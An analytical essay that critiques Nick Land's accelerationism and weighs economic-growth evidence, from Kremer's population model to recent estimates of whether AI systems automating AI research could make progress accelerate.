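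Negarestani also objects that a firm's survival doesn't show that the market selects for intelligence. Suppose one of two machine-tool makers goes bankrupt. The survivor has cleverer engineers, but it also had a cheap government loan, and its rival's factory burned down. Someone who knows only which firm survived can't tell whether its engineers made the difference. Prices are hard to interpret for the same reason. If a rich town outbids a poor one for a medicine, the price reflects how much the rich town could pay, and the sick people in the poor town may have needed the medicine more.

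According to Negarestani, Lê answered this kind of criticism in an earlier essay, where he preferred demonstration to discussion. On that view, only time will tell which ideas are sound, and superior intelligences will correct human illusions better than human argument can. Lê has a point about technical questions. Debate can't make a weak bridge stand, and competition often reveals which of two methods is cheaper, though not whether cheapness is what matters. Negarestani's criticism is therefore strongest against anyone who infers that the winners deserved to win. He does not deny that economic and technical processes can feed on themselves, so the descriptive part of Land's theory has to be judged on other evidence.

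Land predicted in the 1990s that artificial intelligence would overtake biological intelligence within a few decades, and that forecast looks far better today than the 2012 date. But it doesn't confirm his account of capital, since the roboticist Hans Moravec and the novelist Vernor Vinge made similar forecasts at about the same time without treating the economy as a mind.

### The shrinking time to decide

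Land's most original premise is that acceleration makes events come faster while deliberation takes as long as ever. So people are wrong, he says, to assume that if there was once time to think a problem through, there always will be. By the time the public notices that something is out of control, any response would come too late.

A parliament can lose its influence over a technology without becoming slower, if the technology speeds up. Suppose the parliament needs four years to study a new technology and pass a law about it. If a new generation of the technology appears every eight years, the law covers half of that generation's life. If one appears every four years, the law takes effect just as its subject becomes obsolete. If one appears every two years, the law is two generations late.

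This serious problem can arise wherever technology outpaces the people who regulate it. Land also claims that the time available for decisions keeps shrinking. That would require the growth rate to keep rising, or the process to shorten the time for decisions in some other way, and the 2017 introduction contains no measurements of either.

Institutions can also decide in advance. Computers trade too fast for a stock exchange to meet and respond, so exchanges set rules that automatically halt trading when prices fall by a certain percentage. Such a rule takes people months to write, but it then works faster than any person could. A parliament could likewise pass a general law requiring tests before the release of any new AI system, so that it wouldn't need a new law for each generation. Institutions could still run out of time to write such rules, which is a reason to write them early.

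Politics can speed technology up as well as restrain it. Lê describes communism, fascism and social democracy as three attempts to tame capitalism, and compares politics to the effort to build a "friendly" AI. Land agrees that anti-capitalism and AI safety are closely analogous. But governments have often pushed technology forward, as the American government did when it backed interchangeable parts, so the steam-engine governor is a poor model for them.

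### Who controls the machines?

Noys thinks that accelerationists avoid the most important question about technology, which is who controls it. His 2025 essay compares them to the Italian Futurists, artists who celebrated speed and machinery before the First World War. He argues that both groups neglected this question because they treated technology as a mythic force instead of a social reality. Tyler, in *The Future Takes Care of Itself*, similarly objects that treating capital as the main actor obscures workers, laws, colonial violence and class conflict.

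Wark (2017), in *On Nick Land*, finds that Land touched on the question of ownership in his early work but never pursued it. In the 1990s, Land still sometimes described capital as a restraint, and imagined artificial intelligence as an alien that people would hold as property.

In *Teleoplexy*, Land argues that the legal idea of ownership is defective and hides how far capital already runs itself. A company's shareholders may believe they control it, even though competition leaves them few decisions to make. This is partly right, but Land's 2017 introduction to accelerationism uses "automation" and "autonomy" almost as synonyms, and they are different things. A factory that replaces its welders with robots becomes more automated but not more autonomous, because its owners can close it just as easily as before.

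In the conversation with Lê, Land goes further and undermines his own reply. He says that ordinary property exists by permission. A deed to a house is worth little if the government refuses to enforce it, and newspapers, universities and officials can influence what the government does. He borrows this idea from Curtis Yarvin, a blogger and founder of neoreaction, the anti-democratic movement that Land later joined. Yarvin proposed turning the state into a corporation, so that property would no longer depend on a separate political power. Land criticises free-market economists for ignoring the problem, because he thinks a theory of capitalism is incomplete unless it explains how capitalism defends itself politically. This is very close to Noys's question about control, because if capital needs a particular kind of state to protect it, then it depends on something outside the loop.

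Ray Brassier, a philosopher who studied under Land, objected at a 2010 conference on accelerationism at Goldsmiths, in London, that the theory offers tactics without strategy. Land's advice was always to ask where capital is most inhuman and least controlled. Someone could follow that advice from day to day, but a strategy needs a person with a long-term aim who can tell whether each step brings it closer. Land's theory has no place for such a person, so others who do have an aim can use the tactics for their own ends.

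Land would reply that the process doesn't need a strategist. He wrote in 2017 that capital transforms itself more thoroughly than any revolution from outside could, and he agrees with Lê that asking whether they are in favour of it misses the point. The unconditional accelerationists (u/acc), whom Land praised in the same essay, rejected having a political programme on principle. Land himself did not stay so detached, and Brassier later remarked that he had gone from declaring politics dead to quite old-fashioned reactionary politics.

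Lê's paper on Land and Brassier explains that Brassier kept Land's idea that death exposes the limits of human-centred thinking, but attached it to the eventual end of the solar system. The sun will burn out whatever people decide, but markets are not independent of human decisions in this way, because treaties and laws change them all the time.

### How societies contained capitalism

Land's own account of history provides the most damaging evidence against autonomy. Lê suggested that capitalism is universal, a condition of any goal-directed action, and that politics therefore can't threaten it. Land said he sympathised but couldn't agree. He asked why every society had pushed free-market economists to the margins if they had understood the only system that makes sense. He called it deluded to be confident that capitalism must win because it is the only thing that works.

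Land then described capitalism as an "anomalous breakout phenomenon", and even as a failure of human society. The idea comes from the anthropologist Pierre Clastres, by way of Deleuze and Guattari. On this view, capitalism threatens to emerge in every society, and societies organise themselves to prevent it. Land thinks imperial China was extraordinarily good at this, and that only the wars and foreign intrusions of its "century of humiliation" overcame its defences. In his account, Mao's government restored those defences and Deng Xiaoping's reforms let capitalism emerge again. Land suspects that the present leadership is looking for ways to contain it once more.

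Land argues that nobody in Europe was in a position to contain capitalism. The city-states of northern Italy could not agree among themselves, so a military engineer whose invention one city rejected could offer it to a rival. In his account, capitalism began by exploiting this lack of coordination and has spread the same way ever since.

Suppose two cities would both prefer to do without a new cannon. The numbers in this table stand for how well off each city ends up:

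| | City B refuses the cannon | City B buys the cannon |
|---|---|---|
| City A refuses | A 10, B 10 | A 4, B 12 |
| City A buys | A 12, B 4 | A 7, B 7 |

Whatever B does, A is better off buying, since 12 is more than 10 and 7 is more than 4. The same is true of B, so both buy and end up with 7 when they could have had 10. The cannon looks unstoppable to either city. But suppose a league of cities can inspect their arsenals and impose a fine that lowers a buyer's payoff by 4. A city that buys alone now gets 8, less than the 10 it would get if neither bought. A city that buys when its rival does gets 3, less than the 4 it would get by refusing. Both therefore refuse, although the cannon and the engineer's talent haven't changed.

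Land calls his Italian story the crudest possible narrative, and his version of China is also too simple. China under the Song dynasty had large markets, paper money and a substantial iron industry, and historians still dispute why industrialisation began in Europe. Even if the history is wrong, the concession matters because it shows that Land thinks a society that coordinates well can contain capitalism, which escapes when rivals can't coordinate.

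### How much autonomy is left

Even after this concession, techno-capital may still be beyond the control of any single firm, city or country, which is a substantial claim. A country that gives up a powerful technology may lose a war to one that keeps it, and China's old order did break down under foreign pressure. Land also cites the Soviet government, which brought back private trade in 1921 because its people would otherwise have starved while other countries took advantage. But Stalin reversed that decision a few years later, and central planning then lasted for about sixty years.

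Land does not, however, rule out control by many parties acting together. He says that if the West collapsed and China dominated the world without serious competitors, China would probably build a new system of containment. He had already written in *Teleoplexy* that states or other large institutions might abort the singularity, perhaps in the name of friendly AI, and that the route taken could alter the outcome. The autonomy he describes therefore depends on how power is divided among people. This brings him close to Heilbroner, who thought that technology looks autonomous as long as the institutions able to guide it are weak. The main difference is that Heilbroner hoped these institutions would become stronger, while Land hopes they stay weak.

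Lê tries to save the stronger claim by treating politics as a matter of speed. He suggests that humanity can't leave the track it is on but can go faster or slower, and that containment is the slowest setting. Land replied that this was exactly right. He added that the future looks open to the people who act in it, although he thinks the side of destiny is stronger.

But a society that halts capitalism's development for as long as the society lasts has stopped it for everyone who lives there. If every halt counts as a delay, no amount of history could show that this development can end or take a different path. Lê's definition of capitalism causes a similar difficulty. He separates the modern industrial kind, which dates from roughly the seventeenth century, from a universal kind present to some degree in every agent that pursues a goal. Böhm-Bawerk's castaway would already be taking part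 in the universal kind when he makes his bow. People may well go on improving their tools in any society, but they did so for thousands of years without factories or stock markets. The persistence of tool-making therefore can't show that industrial capitalism was inevitable, or that its later stages are.

Land's confidence has risen and fallen with events. He says that neoreaction grew out of despair, because politics seemed to be destroying capitalism and the West was rebuilding its constraints on it. He now thinks the despair was somewhat overstated, because large language models have arrived. Since he could reasonably fear that those constraints would hold, and then change his mind because of a new technology, he is forecasting the result of a contest that is still open.

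## Does the historical record show self-acceleration?

Land gave no measurements of the acceleration he described, but economists have estimated how fast population and output grew over many thousands of years. World growth sped up enormously between prehistory and the 1960s. But income per person in the richest economies has grown at about the same rate for 150 years. The two findings are compatible if the feedback worked mainly through better technology increasing the population, because that effect ended once richer families began to have fewer children.

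### An equation for the growth of ideas

Economists who study where technology comes from often start with this equation:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{\phi}$$

A is again the level of technology, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. L is the number of researchers or, for earlier periods, the number of people who might invent something. The constant δ (delta) sets the overall pace.

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how the rate of progress changes when more people do research at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. It is below 1 if researchers often duplicate one another's work, and above 1 if they learn enough from one another to outweigh the duplication.

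The exponent φ describes how existing technology affects the discovery of new technology. Better instruments make discoveries easier, which raises φ. But earlier researchers may have already made the easiest discoveries, which would lower it. If the two effects cancel out, φ is 0 and a researcher adds the same amount to A regardless of how large A already is. If the second effect is stronger, φ is negative.

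Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, δL^λA^(φ−1). With a fixed number of researchers, it rises with A only if φ is greater than 1.

Now suppose that the number of researchers rises in proportion to technology, perhaps because better farming feeds more people. A can then take the place of L in the equation, so dA/dt is proportional to A^(λ+φ). The growth rate now rises if λ + φ is greater than 1, which is much easier to achieve. With λ at 1, φ at 0.5 and a starting growth rate of 5%, the two cases look like this:

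| Level of technology | Growth rate with a fixed number of researchers | Growth rate if researchers multiply with technology |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 10% |
| 16 | 1.25% | 20% |

The exponents are the same in both columns. Whether technology accelerates itself can therefore depend entirely on whether it also produces more researchers.

### More people, more inventors

Kremer (1993) argues in *Population Growth and Technological Change* that technology probably did accelerate itself for most of history. He assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something, so a larger population produces more inventions, which everyone can then use. He combined this with Thomas Malthus's view that population grows until people have just enough to live on. A better plough then eventually leads to more people, who are no richer than their ancestors. Those people invent more,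 and the cycle repeats.

In this model, population responds strongly to technology. Suppose technology doubles, so the same farmers grow twice as much food. Extra people also grow food, though each adds less than the last because land is limited. If landowners' share of output is a third, as Kremer assumed, income per person returns to its old level only once the population is eight times as large. In the simplest version of the model, population's growth rate is proportional to its size, so population grows hyperbolically.

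Kremer's figures for world population fit this pattern:

| Period | Average growth per year | Time to double at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 BC to 10,000 BC | less than 0.00073% | more than 95,000 years |
| 10,000 BC to AD 1 | 0.037% | 1,900 years |
| AD 1 to 1600 | 0.073% | 950 years |
| 1960s | 2.0% | 34 years |

Across his whole series, which starts a million years ago, the growth rate was about half a percentage point higher for each extra billion people. The pattern broke down during disasters such as the Black Death and the Mongol conquests but returned afterwards.

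The same figures could arise if technology accelerated on its own and population followed. Kremer calculated that this would require φ to be about 4. The doubling of technology since the Second World War would then have increased its growth rate eightfold, which plainly didn't happen. He rejected any value of φ above 1 for a similar reason. Growth in income per person rose from 0.5% to 2% a year over the nineteenth century. If φ were above 1, it should have risen by even more over the twentieth, to above 3.5%, but it didn't.

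Even the best-known case for acceleration counts against the idea that technology speeds itself up regardless of how many people work on it. Kremer's estimates were 0.4 for φ and 1.2 for λ. With those values, each doubling of technology would cut its growth rate by about a third if the population stayed fixed, but raise it by about half if the population doubled too.

### Lands that the sea separated

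Kremer also compared regions that had no contact with one another. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and cut the Old World off from the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania. If larger populations invent more, the largest region should have had the most advanced technology and the most people per square kilometre when Columbus sailed.

| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | Kremer's prediction |
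|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | used to set the model |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0068 | 0 | – |

Larger regions had more advanced technology. The Americas had farms, cities and elaborate calendars, while Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians lacked the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The population of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated the island. If population had no effect on technology, there would be only a 1 in 24 chance of the four regions that still had inhabitants ranking in this order.

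One in 24 is suggestive, but the regions differed in more than size. The Old World had horses, cattle and wheat, for example. Kremer's formula also predicted less than a sixth of the estimated population density of the Americas. And the comparison tests only one part of the loop. It supports the idea that more people invent more, but the Old World would also have come out ahead if its technology had grown at a constant rate slightly higher than everyone else's.

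### One long curve or a few jumps

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson described world economic growth as rising in jumps between three modes, each with a constant growth rate. In his preferred version, output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry. The modes fitted the data with an average error of less than 2%, compared with 10% for a simple hyperbola, but they also had more adjustable numbers, which usually improves a model's fit.

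Jumps could still be a form of self-acceleration. Hanson suggested that a faster growth mode might become possible only once the economy reaches a certain size or density. Slow growth under farming would then have created the conditions for industry. If another jump of similar size followed, the economy would double about every two weeks.

That forecast rests on three earlier jumps, one of them from the evolution of animal brains to the spread of human hunters. Growth in the industrial mode also hasn't sped up as the model implied. Hanson put the doubling time of world output at about 15 years when he wrote, and expected it to fall towards 6 as industry took over. By Roodman's figures, output took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019.

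Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020) fits one continuous curve to world output from 10,000 BC to 2019, allowing for random shocks such as plagues and wars. On that curve, the growth rate is proportional to output raised to the power 0.55, so each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by about 46%. If the pattern continued, output would become infinite in about 2047, give or take 16 years.

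Roodman treats the date as a sign that the economy is unstable, not as a forecast. He tested the model by fitting it to the data up to each point and predicting the next figure. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90% of the model's simulations, while all four figures since 1990 were low relative to the simulations. The errors are not scattered at random, as they would be if the curve were right. Growth rose more sharply in the nineteenth century than the earlier trend implied, and has since been slower and steadier than the curve predicts.

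### How reliable are the ancient figures?

Curves that cover thousands of years also depend on numbers that nobody recorded at the time. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in a book from decades earlier. He concluded that growth rates clearly rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but almost nothing indicates a hyperbolic trend before then. A one-off transition from farming to industry would explain the evidence at least as well.

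Garfinkel also estimated how strongly the population growth rate depended on population size up to 1700. A value of 0 means exponential growth, and 1 means the growth rate was proportional to population size, as in Kremer's simple model. His estimate lay between roughly −0.2 and 0.5, so even if the data were accurate, they couldn't distinguish exponential growth from mild acceleration.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, defended continuous acceleration in the comments on Garfinkel's post. If the world grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, and had grown at the same rate for the previous 10,000 years, it would have grown about 13,000-fold before AD 1. Kremer's figures imply about 40-fold, and bad estimates can't explain so large a gap. But Christiano conceded that the argument is sensitive to the population in AD 1. If the world only doubled between then and 1500, the same calculation gives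 100-fold growth before AD 1, which is much easier to believe.

Even without reliable figures, we can be certain that population growth accelerated. If people had multiplied at the farmers' rate of 0.037% a year throughout the 190,000 years before farming, their numbers would have grown by a factor of more than 10^30, so growth must have been far slower for most of that time. It is unclear whether growth then rose gradually, as Kremer's loop predicts, or in a few jumps with different causes. Garfinkel thinks the eras differed in basic ways. For example, hunters who keep moving can't accumulate much equipment, and farming societies depended on plants and animals for nearly all their energy.

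### Steady growth from ever more research

Reliable figures cover the past two centuries and show little acceleration in the leading economies after the nineteenth century. American income per person has grown an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, according to Roodman's technical paper. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) describes growth at the economic frontier as constant for 150 years.

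*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) estimates that the United States did 23 times as much research in the 2000s as in the 1930s. The paper defines research productivity as the growth rate of technology divided by the number of researchers. Over the same period, research productivity fell by a factor of 41, or about 5% a year. Most of that fall comes from the increase in research, and the rest comes from a decline in the growth rate of technology.

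Bloom and colleagues also looked at particular technologies, because growth might have slowed within old industries while new ones made up for it. Their clearest example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Chipmakers kept up this pace for nearly half a century, but by the end they needed more than 18 times as many researchers for each doubling as in the early 1970s. Research productivity fell by 6.8% a year for chips and by about 5% a year for crop yields, and it fell in more than 85% of the firms in the study.

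The economist Brad DeLong objected to measuring progress in doublings. In Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, he pointed out that chips had become about 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s. The next doubling would add another 32 million times the original density, so it would hardly be surprising if it took many more people than the first. Measured by transistors added, each researcher had become far more productive.

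DeLong's objection and Bloom's finding are both consistent with a φ between 0 and 1. An 18-fold increase over about 22 doublings means each doubling required roughly 14% more researchers than the one before. If λ is 1, this gives a φ of about 0.8. Existing chips therefore helped a great deal with designing better ones, but not enough for a fixed number of researchers to maintain the pace. Bloom's measure is the right one here because self-acceleration concerns the percentage growth rate.

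Recent work suggests that the feedback may be weaker still. In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2023) found that total factor productivity (how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital) grows linearly, rising by a roughly constant amount each year. He also found that this amount increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) also found linear growth across countries and periods, and found that professional forecasters' predictions fit it too.

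Even if productivity grows linearly, income can grow faster, because people also acquire more machinery and education. But linear productivity growth makes the returns to research look worse. If 23 times as much research produces the same yearly gain, returns have fallen even by DeLong's measure. The dates of the increases also fit Garfinkel's account of a few separate jumps better than Kremer's account of smooth acceleration.

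In *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*, Horii (2025) questions whether steady growth in gross domestic product (GDP) is a sign of exponential progress. Standard theories can explain steady growth only if each advance helps the next by exactly the right amount, and Horii argues that detailed evidence doesn't support such a coincidence. In his alternative, the same number of new goods appears each year, and steady GDP growth comes from how their prices and quantities change afterwards.

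### When richer people had fewer children

A single set of exponents can explain both acceleration in the distant past and steady growth since. With Kremer's estimates, λ + φ is 1.6, so growth speeds up as long as population grows with technology. But φ alone is only 0.4, so the acceleration ends if population stops growing with technology.

Kremer's model also explains why population growth would stop accelerating. As inventions came faster, population could no longer grow quickly enough to absorb the gains, and income per person began to rise. At first, families had more surviving children as they grew richer. At higher incomes they had fewer, probably because their time became more valuable and they spent more on each child's education. Population growth in the United States fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. Kremer emphasised that the worldwide slowdown came from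 rising incomes, unlike earlier dips caused by wars and epidemics.

Davidson's *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* therefore finds no contradiction in the historical record. In the most plausible models, ideas get harder to find, so steady growth requires an exponentially growing population. The same models produce acceleration when extra output leads to more people. Roodman's imaginary economy accelerated partly because its labour supply kept growing along with everything else.

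To make up for the missing births by employing more researchers, a rich society has to spend a larger share of its income on research. Suppose a country spends 2% of its income on research, and income per person doubles while the population stays the same. The research budget doubles, but so do researchers' salaries, so the budget still pays for the same number of researchers.

Roodman asks why, if population growth drives technology, American income kept growing at the same rate while population growth fell to a quarter of what it had been. Part of the answer is that rich countries expanded research faster than their populations for decades. American research grew by 4.3% a year from the 1930s, much faster than the population. Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, argues in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2021) that rising education and research spending have kept American growth above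 its long-run rate for more than 50 years.

That can't continue indefinitely, because a country can't employ more than its whole population as researchers. If φ is below 1 and the number of researchers grows at a steady rate n, technology eventually grows at λn/(1 − φ). With Kremer's exponents this is 2n, so 1% more researchers a year would sustain growth of 2%. If the number of researchers stayed constant, the growth rate would drift towards zero. Jones thinks growth could slow markedly, but he also sees a large reserve of talent in China and India, and among women whom barriers have kept out of research.

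This explanation is less secure if φ is much lower than Kremer thought. If American productivity grew by about 1.7% a year while research productivity fell by 5.1% a year, φ would be −2, because with λ at 1, research productivity falls at (1 − φ) times the growth rate of technology. In Kremer's farming world, a doubling of technology brings eight times as many people, which would make growth eight times as fast if ideas were no harder to find. With φ at −2, ideas would become eight times harder to find, so the growth rate would stay the same and the loop would never have produced acceleration.

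Garfinkel similarly warns that Kremer's model may no longer predict hyperbolic growth if one of its key numbers comes from modern data. But the result depends on how much land matters. If landowners' share of output was below a third, population would have responded more strongly and growth would still have accelerated. Nobody knows whether a φ measured in twentieth-century America applies to ancient farmers, who had made few of the easy discoveries. The population loop is therefore a plausible explanation of early acceleration, but the evidence doesn't establish it.

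### Land's loop and the historical record

Land's account has a problem whichever history is right. If growth accelerated gradually from prehistory, as Kremer thinks, the loop operated for thousands of years before industrial capitalism. More food supported more people, who produced more inventions, and this could happen under chiefs and emperors as well as merchants. On this view, commerce may have strengthened the loop later but didn't start it.

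If growth instead jumped around the Industrial Revolution, the timing fits Land's account much better. Commerce and industry could have driven each other as he says, and the rise from 0.5% to 2% over the nineteenth century would be real acceleration. But the growth rate in the leading countries then stayed roughly the same throughout the twentieth century, even though firms went on competing, reinvesting their profits and building better machines. On this reading, Land's loop accelerated growth for about a century, then at best kept it steady for a longer period.

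Land also expected the process to depend less and less on anything outside it. In practice, it still needed human researchers, and profits couldn't increase their number the way they could pay for more machines. Millions of couples had fewer children as they became richer, so the wealth that technology produced weakened the feedback that had sped up its progress. Nobody planned or imposed this, which fits Land's view that no one is in charge, but it counts against his view that the process frees itself from human choices.

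The loop could accelerate again if something other than births increased the supply of researchers. AI systems that can do research would do this, because a company can pay for more of them without waiting for children to grow up.

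## Is AI research now speeding itself up?

AI systems now do much of the work of building new AI systems, and this has probably sped up progress in at least one leading company. For AI research to be self-accelerating in the strict sense, each improvement would also have to keep bringing the next one sooner, even as the easy improvements run out. Current estimates lean towards this happening once AI does all the research, but they rest on little data.

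### Three loops at different speeds

A company can use its current AI system to find a better way of building or running AI, then use the improved system to look for the next improvement. This is the software loop. Suppose the company has enough chips to run 10,000 copies of an AI researcher. If those copies find a way to run the same system with half the computing power, the same chips can run 20,000 copies, which doubles the research workforce. People who expect the loop to speed up progress enormously call the result a software intelligence explosion.

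In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that if AI systems matched human experts at about today's running costs, one leading company's chips could do the work of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ. The paper's co-authors include staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies trying to automate AI research.

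Two slower feedback loops involve hardware. AI can help engineers design better chips, which can run more AI, but manufacturers need years to build factories and start production. AI companies can also spend their revenue on more chips, use them to train better systems, and sell those systems for more revenue. The software loop could be much faster than either, because a company can use an improved system for research almost immediately.

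### When would the software loop accelerate?

Whether AI research is now speeding itself up depends on how quickly good ideas run out. Economists summarise this with a number called r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Software efficiency is how much a company gets out of a given amount of computing power, and cumulative research effort is all the research anyone has done so far. If efficiency doubles whenever that total doubles, r is 1.

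Suppose AI does all the research, the number of chips stays fixed, and twice as many AI researchers make twice as much progress (so λ, in the equation for the growth of ideas, is 1). Each doubling of efficiency then doubles the workforce. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes about 1.78 times as much work as the one before, but with twice the workforce it takes only 1.78 ÷ 2, or about 0.89, times as long. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes about 2.69 times as much work, so it takes about 1.35 times as long as the one before.

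In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months, the next few look like this:

| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 12 months | 16.2 | 21.7 | 29.3 | 39.4 |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1.2 | 12 months | 10.7 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 7.6 |
| 1.9 | 12 months | 8.6 | 6.2 | 4.5 | 3.2 |

Progress therefore accelerates only if r is above 1. Kremer's farming societies had to meet the same condition, except that they added children rather than copies of an AI system.

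Chan and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill recently estimated r at between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. Other estimates vary more widely. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), which Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu wrote with Anson Ho before co-writing the Mechanize essay, found an r of about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. Eth and Davidson argued in 2025 that automating AI research could set off an explosion. In a follow-up on how quick and big it might be, Davidson and Houlden let r vary from 0.4 to 3.6.

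The estimates vary widely, partly because nobody kept good records of research effort, so economists have to infer it from rough substitutes such as the number of people in a field. AI companies also bought more chips in the same years that they hired more people, so it is hard to tell from their past progress what extra researchers would have achieved without the extra chips.

Even if r is above 1, the acceleration may build slowly. Starting from one doubling a year, as in the table, the pace of progress would take about eight years to rise tenfold with r at 1.2, and about three years with r at 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that at Ho and Whitfill's values the tenfold rise would come within about a year and a half of full automation, but this assumes a faster starting pace, which the sudden arrival of millions of AI researchers might provide.

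Acceleration also depends on how much room software has to improve. If r is 1.2, software must become about a million times as efficient before the pace of progress rises tenfold, compared with about 130 times if r is 1.9. Nobody knows how far software can improve before it nears a physical or mathematical limit, and r would fall as it approached that limit.

### Does scarce computing power block the loop?

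AI systems that do research need chips both to run and to test their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) separates the computing power that companies use for training, for experiments and for running these AI researchers. A shortage of any of these could hold up progress. A company can move chips from one use to another, but the chips that run an extra AI researcher are then unavailable for its experiments.

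The dispute is about how far extra thinking can make up for a lack of experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their simpler model implied that computing power and research labour are substitutes, so plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. A second model, which accounted for the growing size of the most advanced AI systems, implied that they are complements, so extra researchers would soon be of little use without more chips.

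The two models give different results because they make different assumptions about experiments. If an idea can be tested reliably only on a nearly full-sized AI system, a fixed stock of chips allows a fixed number of tests a year, however many AI researchers are waiting to run them. If a test on a tiny system is just as informative, the same chips allow thousands. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, and that further research might improve these predictions. But small experiments may become less informative as the largest systems grow. Ten years of data from four companies isn't enough to determine which assumption is right.

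In an intermediate case, the speed of AI research is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times computing power to the power 0.45, a formula suggested by Ryan Greenblatt and cited by Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR. Under that formula, doubling the AI workforce while the chips stay fixed makes research only 1.46 times as fast. With r at 1.2, the next doubling of efficiency still needs 1.78 times as much work, so it would take 1.22 times as long as the previous one, and the software loop would slow down.

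Under this formula, r must exceed about 1.8 for the loop to accelerate. Most of Ho and Whitfill's estimates are below that, so they support a software intelligence explosion only if r measures what extra researchers achieve without extra chips. If r measures the effect of increasing researchers and chips together, the estimates are evidence against an explosion.

Tasks that only people can do might also limit the loop. Suppose a research project takes 100 days of work, and an AI system could do 90 of them. Even if the AI finishes its share instantly, 10 days remain, so the project can't go more than ten times as fast. Making the AI cheaper or quicker doesn't raise that limit, but a more capable AI that takes over half of the remaining human work would raise it to twenty times. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models both kinds of improvement, with better technology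 getting more AI research from each chip and shrinking the share of tasks that need people. The model leaves out shortages of chips for training and experiments, so it can't show that the loop would overcome them.

Some steps also take time no matter who does them. A large training run can last three months or more. Companies can improve an existing system in the meantime, though nobody knows how much progress this would allow.

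### From faster coding to faster research

In the most careful test of whether AI speeds up programmers, AI slowed them down. In early 2025, METR gave 16 experienced open-source developers 246 tasks on projects they knew well and randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. According to Kwa, the developers were about 20% slower with AI but believed it had made them about 20% faster.

The AI systems in that trial are long out of date, but METR has struggled to repeat it. Kwa says developers came to rely on AI so much that their preferences ruled out another randomised trial. If the people who gain most from AI refuse to work without it, a trial of the remaining volunteers would understate its effect.

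METR has therefore also asked people how much AI helps them. In its May 2026 survey, the typical respondent thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and about 3 times as fast (METR, 2026). The typical estimate for a year earlier was 1.3 times as valuable, but the trial, which took place at about that time, showed that developers could be wrong even about whether AI was helping. METR was also sceptical of Anthropic's survey of its own staff, criticising the survey's sample size and framing in a review of the company's February 2026 risk report (METR, 2026).

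Kwa tried to avoid relying on people's impressions by starting with how much code they produced. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 each contributor added eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and AI helped only with coding, a standard economic formula implies that they became √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. The result barely changes over a middle range of assumptions about how easily coding and other work can replace each other, provided that researchers divide their time sensibly. Kwa rules out the extreme case in which neither can replace the other, because code output could then have at most doubled.

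This method is weak because eight times as much code may not be eight times as useful. In METR's trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as much code for a task when they could use AI. Correcting for that lowers Kwa's estimate to about 2. People also use AI to write programs they would never have bothered to write by hand. Allowing for such problems, Kwa's best guess is about 2.5.

Research as a whole speeds up less than researchers do, because it also depends on chips. Greenblatt's formula implies that researchers who are 2.8 times as productive make research only about 1.8 times as fast. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that engineers working 1.6 times as fast raise the overall pace of AI progress by only 15% to 20%. Engineering is only part of research labour, and better software is only part of what makes AI more capable.

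### What AI systems can and can't do in research

AI systems have taken over longer pieces of work. METR measures this with a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a system completes half the time. The best systems had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports a time horizon of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, doubling about every 3.6 months. METR originally estimated a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025, so growth has sped up.

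The systems do less well on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The systems were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. One reason is that companies train AI largely by rewarding correct answers, which is straightforward in mathematics and coding but harder for tasks such as choosing a new research direction.

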